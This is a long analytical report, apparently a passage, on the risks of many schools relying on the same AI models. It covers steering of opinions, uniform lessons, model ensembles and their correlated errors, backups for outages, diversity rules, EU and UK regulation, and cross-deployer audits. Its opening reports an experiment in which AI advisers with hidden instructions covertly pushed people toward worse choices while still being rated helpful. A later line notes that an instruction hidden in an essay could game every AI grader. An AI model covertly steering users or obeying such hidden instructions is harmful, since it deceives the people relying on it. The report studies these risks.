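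An AI can covertly steer people on the same question they asked it about. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option increased preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Most participants still called those advisers helpful. However, choosing a fitness tracker differs from changing a political belief, and participants may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

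Another experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues is the closest test of whether a model's default leanings shift people's views. In it, 1,523 Americans discussed policies for three minutes each with models chosen for being relatively liberal or conservative on the topic. When a model had no instruction to take a side, the average shift toward its measured position was −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Instructing the model to argue for that side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

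For a national tutor, then, a sentence in the system prompt could matter more than the model's own political lean.

The finding of no effect without instructions may not hold everywhere. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations shifted opinions even when the assistant was in a "non-directive" condition. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), AI advisers stated opinions more often than human advisers and seemed more convincing, yet people's donation decisions were the same as without any advice.

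Even a very small effect on students' opinions could add up if it always went in the same direction, as with a shared grader's bias. If a tutor shifted opinion by 1 percentage point among 500,000 students, about 5,000 more of them would give the answer it favoured.

These studies of adults do not settle what happens to children. Children may be easier to influence because they know less about many topics and their school has told them to learn from the tutor. They may also be harder to influence because they hear about the same topics from parents, friends and teachers, or pay little attention to the tutor. A shift of 1 point or 21 points among adults is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of several years of lessons.

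### Haven't textbooks already standardised lessons?

Before ChatGPT was released, Blodgett and Madaio warned in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) that foundation models could make teaching methods, content and ideas about learning more uniform. They were responding to a Stanford report that proposed using such models to expand access to education. They gave the example of an AI teacher trained on lecture videos from online courses, which might favour lecturing over more active ways of learning. They also cited a filter for web text that disproportionately removed dialects associated with minorities.

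They argued from earlier technologies and did not test AI lessons. The findings on mathematics problems and essay comments support their general prediction. Their emphasis on the original training data fits the evidence on political lean less well, because much of that lean appeared during post-training.

One objection is that schools have long used common textbooks and national curricula. Blodgett and Madaio themselves call educational standards such as the US Common Core an earlier way of teaching at scale. If thousands of classes already do the same textbook exercise, AI could even increase variety by giving each class a different one.

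Sharing materials is not new, as the objection says, but a shared textbook can still include a wide range of tasks. The human-written problems in Tan and colleagues' study came from one standard curriculum, yet they covered a wider range of work than the models' problems. If two schools switched from that curriculum to AI, their exercises might differ, but students at both might do more calculation and less of everything else. If a school's curriculum had a poor range of tasks, switching to AI could widen it.

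Older materials can have the same gaps in viewpoint. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* describes existing curricula as predominantly Western, and *I for One Welcome Our New Computer Overlords* notes that lesson plans from online marketplaces can contain harmful accounts of events such as the Civil Rights Movement. An AI-made lesson may be an improvement for a teacher who would otherwise download one of those plans.

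A clearer difference is that textbooks get more public scrutiny than AI-made lessons. Blodgett and Madaio point out that people often argue publicly about what a curriculum should contain. Anyone can read a textbook before a school adopts it, but a model writes a new lesson for each request, and the provider's staff make most of the decisions that shape it where teachers can't see them. A parent who objects to a textbook chapter can show it to the school board, while an AI-made lesson may exist only in one teacher's account.

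How much AI narrows lessons also depends on what it replaces. If a teacher keeps the textbook and uses AI for extra calculation practice, students may lose nothing. But if AI replaces the discussions, local examples and unusual problems that teachers used to add, lessons lose variety they had even when schools shared a textbook.

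## Do several models together fail less often than one?

Several models together can make fewer mistakes than one, but usually only slightly fewer than the best of them, because they tend to be wrong about the same things. A group of models that work on one task together, for example by majority vote, is called an ensemble. A school might also want a second model to take over when the first is down, or to alert a teacher to a possible mistake when the two disagree. A pair of models that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

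The argument for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With nine independent graders who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if all nine are wrong about the same 20% of answers, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single grader.

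### The effective number of votes

Most panels fall between these extremes, and the variance formula for the thousand schools shows where. Suppose that k models take the place of the schools, that each model's score has variance σ², and that every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ. Dividing the formula by k², because a vote depends on the average score instead of the total, gives:

variance of the average = (σ²/k)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

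The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Dividing the top and bottom by k turns this into 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. As the panel grows, (1 − ρ)/k shrinks towards zero, so for any positive ρ the effective number of votes can approach 1/ρ but never exceed it. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand models are worth slightly less than two votes.

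### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever label most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives:

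9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, a difference of two items. On two similar datasets and a test of chatbot replies, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Voting still has some value for a school that doesn't know which model is best, since the average model in the main test was right only 67.5% of the time. To find the best model, the school would have to test them all on work whose correct marks it already knows.

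Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the nine models had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% expected from independent errors. On more than half of those items, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so a user would have seen no disagreement between them. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

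More elaborate methods hardly helped. Giving the more accurate models more weight raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Kohli chose many sentences that people disagree about, but the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

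Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated this panel by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100, as if annotators were interchangeable. Using nine people instead of ten, to match the number of models, would give about 3.9 to 5.5 votes. A more serious problem is that the answer key is the majority label among the same 100. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the correct answer, and a model that read it properly is scored as wrong. The human figure therefore leaves out mistakes that most people share, while the models' shared mistakes still count. A panel of teachers with similar training might be much less independent than the estimate suggests.

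### When a panel beats its best member

A panel with few effective votes can still outperform its best member. In *SynthAVE*, an Amazon project, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three different prompts each, making 21 judges. The judges checked whether descriptions of 12,726 products supported a stated detail, such as a colour. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge, so it made about 40% fewer errors.

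The researchers' answer key probably exaggerates this advantage. They accepted the original label whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, and asked an expert only about the other 11% of cases. If the majority and the original label made the same mistake, the panel was therefore marked correct and any judge who disagreed was marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels found that 3% were clearly wrong.

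Adding models helped more than adding prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. A school that asks one chatbot the same question in three wordings is therefore unlikely to get three independent opinions.

Choosing a panel by its effective number of votes alone can also be a mistake. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two chatbot replies in a general test and a safety test. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors in the general test had a correlation of 0.56, so together they amounted to 1.41 effective votes. The mixed panel in the table combines these three with three Gemini models and five small open models.

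| Panel | General test: effective votes | General test: majority right | Safety test: effective votes | Safety test: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The mixed panel had the most effective votes in both tests, but it was the most accurate only in the safety test, where the large models were not much better than the small ones. In the general test, the small models were so much weaker that their independence could not make up for their mistakes. The formula measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make.

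A panel's effective number of votes can miss a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that judges with a known bias were often wrong on the same items. The ten-judge panel's effective number of votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority vote had become less reliable.

Correlated votes can make a panel of models misleading for comparing products. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, one system looked significantly better when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but not when they counted each item once. If a ministry asks ten models to compare two tutors' replies to 100 pupils, it gets 1,000 votes but only 100 separate observations.

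### Exams and essays

Voting among models has brought little improvement on university-level exam questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. A majority vote of all twelve was right 88.0% of the time, slightly less than the best single model's 88.3%. On 3.5% of the questions, all twelve were wrong. The best group of four reached 89.4%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of 359 bioengineering questions, the best group of five scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%. One of the five was a very small model, so a weak model can sometimes add a useful vote. But both studies chose these groups after the results were in, so a school choosing in advance should expect to gain less.

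The results for grading are mixed. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026) found in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* that simple combinations of Grok and GPT came no closer to human marks on 180 pieces of software engineering coursework. However, *GradeLegal* (2026) found that the best ensembles of open models graded German law exams better than any single member. This improvement could matter to universities that must keep students' answers on their own computers and so cannot use the strongest commercial models.

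*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found that averaging the marks of GPT, Claude and Gemini was no more accurate than using the best of the three at each university. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the graders make in the same direction. If three models give 61, 63 and 65 to an essay that deserves 75, their average is still 12 points too low. However, the best model differed between universities, and the average came close to the best at all three universities. The researchers call this "insurance", because a university can avoid choosing a poor grader without knowing which model suits its students.

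### Several assistants for one learner

A pupil can also work with several assistants instead of receiving one combined answer. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested this with online volunteers, who solved two mathematics problems like those in US college entrance exams. After each problem, some volunteers discussed it with an AI tutor for five minutes. Others talked to two AI "peers", one that tended to make arithmetic mistakes and one that tended to misunderstand concepts. A third group had the tutor and both peers, and a control group had no help. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute and solved two similar problems alone.

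| Help during the lesson | Correct answers when working alone |
|---|---|
| None | about 42% |
| Two peers | about 48% |
| Tutor | about 59% |
| Tutor and two peers | about 65% |

The tutor clearly helped, but adding the peers made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.307). The experiment was too small to settle whether adding them helps. The researchers had estimated that they needed about 600 participants and recruited 614, but they kept only 315 after excluding the rest, many of whom may have been bots. The analysis they had planned also failed to produce a result, so they used simpler tests.

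The tutor and both peers all ran on GPT-5.2, with instructions that gave them different roles, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that several models are better than one. If GPT-5.2 was wrong about a topic, all three could be wrong about it, and the peers' deliberate mistakes would not reveal the problem. A school that wants pupils to practise spotting errors could still set up such peers without paying for a second model.

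In the same researchers' writing experiment, participants wrote short essays alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. With both, each assistant had its own role, such as suggesting counterarguments or checking the logic. The average similarity between different writers' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). This experiment also lost many participants, keeping 247 of 419. Participants with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and their essays were no better.

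If two assistants do preserve variety, the reason could be the second model or the division of roles, since the experiment changed both together. Separating them would require two more groups, one in which a single model played both roles and one in which two models both acted as general assistants. If the division of roles is the reason, a school might not need to buy a second model, because a better system prompt might be enough.

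### A backup for outages

A backup needs separate logins, networks and data centres from the main service, but it doesn't need to make different mistakes. Models from different companies may not have that separation. The Amazon panel's seven models came from seven companies, but the researchers reached all of them through one Amazon cloud service, so a single fault there could have stopped all 21 judges.

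An ensemble can make outages worse if it needs an answer from every member. At the uptimes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported before their outages in September 2026, a system that needed both ChatGPT and Claude would be down about 0.96% of the time, or almost four hours of lessons a quarter. If their outages were independent, a system that could run on either would be down for only about half a minute of lessons a quarter. The overlap on 3 September suggests that half a minute is too optimistic, but a backup would still have helped for more than an hour, while Claude was down and ChatGPT was working.

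Switching models can also change how well the system works. In the British marking study, each model did best with a different prompt, and giving Gemini the university's full marking guide raised its average error by 1.26 points but made almost no difference to the other two. A school should test its backup in advance, with instructions written for that model. For exam grading, waiting may be better than switching. In the Estonian trial, GPT-4.1 scored grade 12 essays about 3 points out of 27 higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on average, so switching halfway through would have changed some students' scores for reasons unrelated to their essays.

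### Disagreement as a warning

Two models that disagree cannot both be right, so a disagreement can tell a teacher where to look even when a vote would not find the correct answer. In the Amazon project, the majority's accuracy depended strongly on how many judges supported it:

| Share of the 21 judges who agreed | Share of products | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 1.4% | 65.1% |
| 50–70% | 9.4% | 79.5% |
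| 70–85% | 11.0% | 91.1% |
| Over 85% | 78.2% | 98.8% |

The answer key inflates the last figure, but the expert's check supports the general pattern. The expert rejected none of the 100 accepted labels on which the judges were unanimous, but 12 of the 300 on which they disagreed. Reviewing every product with less than 70% agreement would mean checking only about 11% of all products.

Having a person check only the items on which the models disagree works less well when disagreement is common. In Kohli's main test, at least one judge dissented on 68% of the items. Those items contained about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but a teacher would have to check two-thirds of the work to find them.

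Agreement between models can also give false reassurance. In the British marking study, the three models agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where their marks matched the human ones least. If all the models mark excellent work too low, a system that sends only disputed marks to a teacher will miss the error. Teachers would also need to check a random sample of the marks the models agree on.

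### One ensemble for everyone

If combining models helps, every school or firm could use the same combination. Hedden and Raghavan use this possibility to defend monoculture. Polyculture can produce better decisions because its members have different information, but a shared ensemble could use all of that information. At worst, it could reproduce the decisions the separate systems would have made.

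In a simulated job market with 1,000 candidates, each firm had its own imperfect estimate of every candidate's ability, and a shared ensemble averaged these estimates. Firms that used the ensemble hired the best people, followed closely by firms that used their own estimates, and then by firms that shared a single unaveraged estimate. The ensemble did better than separate estimates because each hiring decision drew on every firm's information instead of one firm's.

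The simulation assumes that the firms' errors are independent. Each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so averaging ten estimates reduces it to about 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.391, like those of Kohli's models, the formula for the variance of an average gives a standard deviation of about 0.34. Correlation would also weaken the polyculture, so it doesn't necessarily change which arrangement is better. Hedden and Raghavan expect correlated errors from people as well as algorithms, and cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

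A shared ensemble may also be harder to game. If a trick works on only one of three equally weighted graders, the average score rises by a third of that grader's increase, whereas real improvement should raise all three scores. This protection disappears if the same trick works on every model, as an instruction hidden in an essay might.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such an ensemble is practical. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central designer may not find it worthwhile to collect both. This is less of an obstacle in essay grading, where every model can read the same text. But a shared ensemble is still a monoculture, so a student it misjudges will get the same result at every college that uses it.

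### What a second opinion costs

Fees rise quickly with the size of the panel. In the medical test, asking all twelve models cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one, and the panel was slightly less accurate. The best group of four cost 3.1 times as much for a gain of 1.1 points. The total can still be small. The Amazon project paid $290.50 for all 21 judges to check its 12,726 products, or about 2.3 cents per product. At that price, checking a million short answers would cost about $23,000, though essays would cost more because they are longer.

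Teachers' time could easily cost more than the models. If the judges disagreed about 11% of those million answers, and a teacher spent one minute on each disputed answer, the review would take about 1,800 hours. A school would also have to vet how each additional provider handles student data.

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain, which would avoid most of the extra fees. But it is hard to know when a model is uncertain. The models in the British marking study produced a confidence estimate for each mark, but the researchers found these estimates uninformative and left them out of their analysis. A university could instead consult a second model whenever a mark falls close to a pass mark or a degree boundary, where a small error matters most.

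## Should schools or regulators require a diversity of models?

Requiring a second model makes sense where an interruption would do serious damage, as in a national online exam. But there is little evidence that a general quota on models would improve schooling. A quota would make very large failures rarer and small ones more common. It would help least with wrong answers, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. No law seems to require schools to use different models or limit how many schools may use the same one.

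### What the proposals would change

The strictest proposal comes from Creel and Hellman, who made the moral case against shared decision systems. As quoted by Hedden and Raghavan, they suggest a law that would stop any single firm, or the algorithm it sells, from coming to "dominate an entire sector" such as hiring or lending. The quoted passage gives no percentage, and the law's effect would depend heavily on what the cap applies to. Five screening companies with 20% of the market each would satisfy a cap on companies even if all five had built their products on the same base model. A cap on base models would prevent that, but to enforce it a regulator would have to find out which model each product uses. The regulator would also need a way to decide who has to give up the most popular product once it reaches its limit.

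*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues for more routes to success, which is a different aim from having more suppliers. It borrows Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision people must get past to reach later opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it rules someone out instead of counting against them. In one thought experiment, a society gives all its rewards to warriors and selects them by a single contest at age sixteen. Even if every child had the same training, those whose talents lay elsewhere would have no way to do well.

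By this reasoning, a single university entrance essay is a severe bottleneck whichever company's model marks it. Using three marking models would reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but a student who writes badly under time pressure would still fail. Letting applicants qualify with a portfolio or a trial course would help that student but would not create more places. Fishkin's principles, which Jain and colleagues adopt, also include making valued roles less competitive, which no purchasing rule could do.

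Creel, who also worked on *Algorithmic Pluralism*, prefers a third approach in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. Firms could keep using the same model, but each would make some of its screening decisions at random. Suppose ten universities use the same model and send the top 70% of applications to a human reader, so the same 30% never reach one. If each university instead sent a random tenth of the low scorers to a reader, a low scorer who applied to all ten would have a 65% chance of at least one reading (1 − 0.9^10). To keep the readers' workload the same, each university would have to drop about 4% of the higher scorers, but hardly any of them would be dropped by all ten.

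Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would achieve much. They concede that a reading or an interview may bring encouragement or practice, but argue that it is often worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. In the example, random readings would help mainly if readers sometimes overruled the model. Randomness is also hard to justify where each student's result should depend only on their own work, since a student who reaches the pass mark shouldn't fail the course by lottery.

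The simplest proposal is to buy from several suppliers. The table compares what each approach changes, based on how the proposals work.

| Proposal | What it varies | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a company's or algorithm's share | Brand or decision algorithm, depending on the wording | Base model, cloud, training data |
| Algorithmic pluralism | Decision rules and routes to a place | Brand, base model, cloud |
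| Randomised decisions | Who gets through a given screening | Everything else, including the model |
| Several suppliers | Brand and system prompt | Base model, cloud, training data |

None of the four guarantees different training data, which is one of the likelier causes of shared mistakes.

### Estonia: two brands for teachers, one for students

Estonia's AI Leap programme has agreements with both OpenAI and Google. According to Apolitical, teachers had free access to ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025, but The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reported in October 2025 that they had one of the two and that access to both was planned.

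Offering both ChatGPT and Gemini did not lead to equal use. In a survey of nearly 800 teachers in spring 2026, 95% had used AI in their work. Most used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). A teacher who knows both can switch during an outage or compare their answers, but one who has used only ChatGPT would first have to learn Gemini.

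Students in Estonia have a single app, which runs on ChatGPT Edu, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. A fault in that model could therefore reach student users across the country, even though their teachers have a choice.

Having one app saves work and money. The app's developers keep testing it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning. They have also set it to answer in Estonian and to direct students in difficulty to Estonian support services. A second app on another base model would need much of this work again, for a language with only about a million speakers. The pilot year's budget was €4 million for about 20,000 students, or €200 each. If adapting and testing a second app cost €400,000 (an invented figure), that would add €20 per student.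 For the 450,000 pupils England hopes to reach with AI tutors, the same work would cost less than €1 each.

AI Leap commissioned an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which finished it in June 2026. The assessment's 12 risks include a price rise by the provider, a service failure that interrupts teaching, and an externally controlled app that conveys values at odds with Estonia's. It also lists the risk that an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure would be lower in quality and security than one that relies on a foreign cloud, so reducing dependence on a foreign provider could result in a worse tutor.

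### England: eight suppliers and an unknown number of models

In June 2026, the UK government announced that six British companies would each receive £300,000 to develop AI tutors for pupils in years 9 and 10. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* lists them as Eedi, ElevenLabs, Learn Anything, Medly AI, Pearson and Zero Gravity. Kenney (2026), in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*, counted eight suppliers in total, including Google and Flint. Within weeks, Google had left and PA Consulting had replaced it. The government would not discuss the negotiations but said it would be wrong to offer one supplier better terms than the others. Offering identical terms is fair to the bidders, but a programme that does so can lose one of the few companies that make their own base models.

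The government has not said publicly which base models the suppliers use. The science and technology department's contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, lists none, and neither does the programme's web page, *AI Classroom Tutors*. Computer Weekly names only one AI developer as a partner, Anthropic, which is working with Pearson. The eight products could therefore run on eight base models, or on two or three.

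To see why this matters, suppose that 450,000 pupils are divided equally among eight tutors, and that each base model has an independent 2% chance per year of a faulty update that affects everyone who uses it. Let H be the sum of the squares of each base model's share of pupils. Competition authorities use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is. Here it is also the chance that two pupils picked at random depend on the same model, and it plays the part that the correlation ρ played for the thousand schools:

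standard deviation of the share affected = √[0.02 × 0.98 × H]

In the middle row of the table, five of the eight tutors use one base model, two use a second and one uses a third, so H is (5/8)² + (2/8)² + (1/8)², or about 0.47.

| Base models behind the eight tutors | Expected share affected | Standard deviation | Chance that any pupils are affected | Most pupils one faulty model can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
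| One | 2% | 14 points | 2% | 450,000 |
| Three, unequally shared | 2% | 9.6 points | 5.9% | 281,250 |
| Eight | 2% | 4.9 points | 14.9% | 56,250 |

The expected harm is the same in every row. Using more models makes it more likely that some pupils will have a bad year, but greatly reduces the number of pupils that one fault can affect. A ministry that counted brands would place itself in the bottom row, whichever row it was actually in.

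Besides a base model, the suppliers will share a single "high-quality, all-encompassing standard", which they will help to design, according to DSIT's notice. The government is also writing national benchmarks to test AI models before schools try them. Good benchmarks should screen out some bad tutors, but if every company adjusts its product to pass the same tests, the products may all be weak at whatever the tests leave out. Downes (2026) reports in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* that Ben Williamson, who studies education policy, objects that the plan for a national AI tutoring standard leaves little room for public debate about a contested technology.

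The variety may also be temporary. The eight contracts pay for research and development. The government would buy any tutors separately, and it could buy only one. Trying eight tutors and then keeping the best is sensible, provided the trial lasts long enough to show which works best.

Relying on fewer suppliers is less risky if schools can leave them. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Estonia's education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (2026) defines vendor lock-in as a customer's dependence on products whose closed technology makes switching costly. The English programme is looking at how to keep the data that tutors produce about pupils from being trapped in one supplier's tool. If a pupil's records can move to a new tutor, a school can switch after a bad update or a price rise without having paid for two products all along.

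### The costs of a requirement

Requiring a diversity of models would give some pupils a weaker tool. Suppose the best AI tutor misleads 3% of pupils about fractions and the second best misleads 5%. If all 450,000 pupils use the best one, it misleads 13,500 of them. If a rule moves half of them to the second, the total rises to 18,000. In return, a fault in one tutor can affect at most half the pupils. A ministry might accept this for an exam that everyone sits on the same morning, but it is hard to justify for everyday lessons, where 4,500 more pupils would certainly be misled and a teacher can work around an outage. Keeping the second tutor as a backup avoids most of this harm, since pupils use it only while the better one is down.

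Someone also has to vet each extra product. Lucas (2026) reports in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* that a government-backed pilot in England found most of the claims education technology firms made about their products "impossible to substantiate". A school that had to choose a second AI tutor would often have to do so without reliable evidence.

Central vetting could reduce this burden. In November 2026, the government set out plans to certify the safety of education technology, and it may make participation a legal requirement if few companies join (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). Schools could then choose among several products without repeating the checks, but they could not learn from a safety certificate whether two of those products share a base model.

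Buying software centrally to save money can reduce the variety of models schools use. Dyson (2026) reports in *DfE aims to secure schools 'fair' computer software deals* that ministers are planning a £360 million scheme to lower schools' software costs. A central buyer usually gets the largest discounts by promising a supplier many customers. It could split schools between two suppliers, but each would probably offer a smaller discount.

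Parents may object if the quality of a child's tutor depends on which supplier the school was assigned. The objection is stronger for grading, because two students could hand in equally good essays and get different marks. Suppose one of three graders takes 0.3 points off essays written in a plain style and the other two don't. If each school uses one grader, plain writers at a third of the schools lose 0.3 points in every course. If every school rotates the three graders among its courses, all plain writers lose about 0.1 points on average, so the total loss is the same but spread over more students. A cap on each grader's share of the market would allow either arrangement, so it would not by itself protect the worst-affected students.

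Rotating graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and often they make the same ones. When models share mistakes, a diversity rule has all of these drawbacks and still leaves students with the same wrong answers or harsh marks. It can also make a bias harder to trace. Hedden and Raghavan point out that under a monoculture, outcomes follow directly from one algorithm's ranking, whereas under a polyculture they depend on the interaction among many algorithms' rankings.

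### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies four educational uses of AI as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for cheating during tests. Hiring software is also high-risk. An AI tutor that evaluates pupils' answers to decide what they study next probably counts as high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains a topic may not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. Schools must monitor the systems they use.

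These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even when the duties apply, they will cover one system at a time, so a single AI grader could meet all of them and still mark every essay in a country. The Act lets providers make a high-risk system robust through backups, but it does not require a backup to use a different model. It comes closest to addressing concentration in its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, and the Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business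 users have access. If the Commission decides that the model poses a systemic risk, the provider takes on extra safety duties but does not have to limit the number of users. IAPP's *Beyond job displacement* notes that EU laws on AI and cybersecurity do not explicitly cover some questions of business continuity and disaster recovery.

Competition law isn't designed to ensure a diversity of models. In the EU and the US, a company may generally hold a large market share as long as it doesn't win or use it by unlawful means. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) lists a series of US lawsuits over software that competitors share, including RealPage's for setting rents. In one of them, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competing hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. These cases concern prices, so they offer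 little help to a student whom several colleges reject because they bought the same grader.

### What financial authorities have said

Regulators have gone further in finance than in education. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to check for concentration before they buy technology for an important function. They must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether they already depend heavily on it, and weigh the costs and benefits of using others. The law doesn't cap any provider's share, but EU supervisors oversee the providers they judge critical to the whole sector. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

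The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported that efforts to monitor dependence on such models were at an early stage and lacked good data. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the regulators, called in January 2026 for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI-driven shock.

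Financial firms can also make one another's losses worse. If many funds follow similar models and sell the same asset, its price falls, which can force other funds to sell. A tutor failing in one school does not make a tutor in another school more likely to fail, so regulators have less reason to intervene in everyday tutoring than in banking. National exams are more like banking, because universities and employers rely on the same results and a delay in one exam can hold up decisions across the country. An exam board could easily adopt the EU's questions for banks by asking, before it signs a contract, how it would run or mark the exam if the provider failed in the week it was needed.

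## How can a shared failure be found across many schools?

A shared failure is easiest to find when many schools pool their records and run the same test questions through every product they use. One school usually has too few cases to notice a rare mistake. Even if it notices one, it can't tell whether other schools have the same problem. A study that compares results across many deployers is called a cross-deployer audit. Researchers have done one in hiring, but nobody seems to have published one in education.

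### What one school can see

Suppose an AI tutor has a blind spot that affects 1 in 2,000 interactions. If a school reviews 1,000 randomly chosen interactions, the chance that it sees no cases is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. If 50 schools each review 1,000 interactions, about 30 will see no cases, 15 will see one, and five will see two or more. Together, the schools can expect to see 25 cases.

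A teacher who sees one odd explanation has little reason to suspect a pattern, especially among other mistakes. If the tutor also makes unrelated mistakes in 1% of interactions, each school will find about ten in its review, and the pooled reviews will contain about 500. Someone has to sort the mistakes by type before the 25 similar ones stand out.

Pooling also divides the work. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, reviewers must read about 6,000 interactions. At two minutes each, that would take one school 200 hours, but 50 schools could do it in four hours each.

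These figures apply when the cases are spread evenly across schools. If they all occur in five schools whose pupils share a first language, the rate in those schools is 1 in 200, and each can expect five cases in its review. Those schools might well notice the problem on their own, while the pooled rate of 1 in 2,000 would make it look minor. An audit should therefore keep each school's results as well as the total.

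### Steps in a cross-deployer audit

The table is partly inferred from how schools buy and run AI products.

| Step | Who holds the information | What can block access |
|---|---|---|
| List the model and version behind each product | App companies and model providers | Confidential contracts, undisclosed models |
| Run the same test through every product | Schools (accounts), universities and exam boards (student work) | Terms of use, limits on consent, exam security |
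| Collect incidents in one format | Teachers, schools and whoever stores the chat logs | Privacy law, separate approvals for each school |
| Link results for the same student | Schools, exam boards and ministries | Privacy law, incompatible student records |
| Compare joint failures with chance | The auditor, if the other steps succeed | Missing totals, a supplier's veto over publication |

**Listing the models.** The list of models needs dates as well as names, so that an auditor can check whether a rise in mistakes followed an update. It may also need several entries for one product. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that AI systems rarely consist of a single model. A tutoring app might use one model to explain, another to mark answers and a third to block unsafe messages.

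Outsiders can rarely compile such a list. Connor Toups, who led the 2023 study of commercial systems that failed on the same inputs, told Stanford HAI that the team did not know who was using those systems or where. The Social Science Research Council's *Opening the Book* presents a rubric for transparency about AI in educational products, but companies don't have to answer it. A district, however, can make disclosure a condition of purchase.

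**Running a common test.** The auditor should send the questions through each school's own product, with its system prompt and settings in place, and repeat them to allow for randomness in the replies. If the auditor knows which model each product uses, the pattern of failures suggests where the fault lies:

| Which products fail on the question | Likely source |
|---|---|
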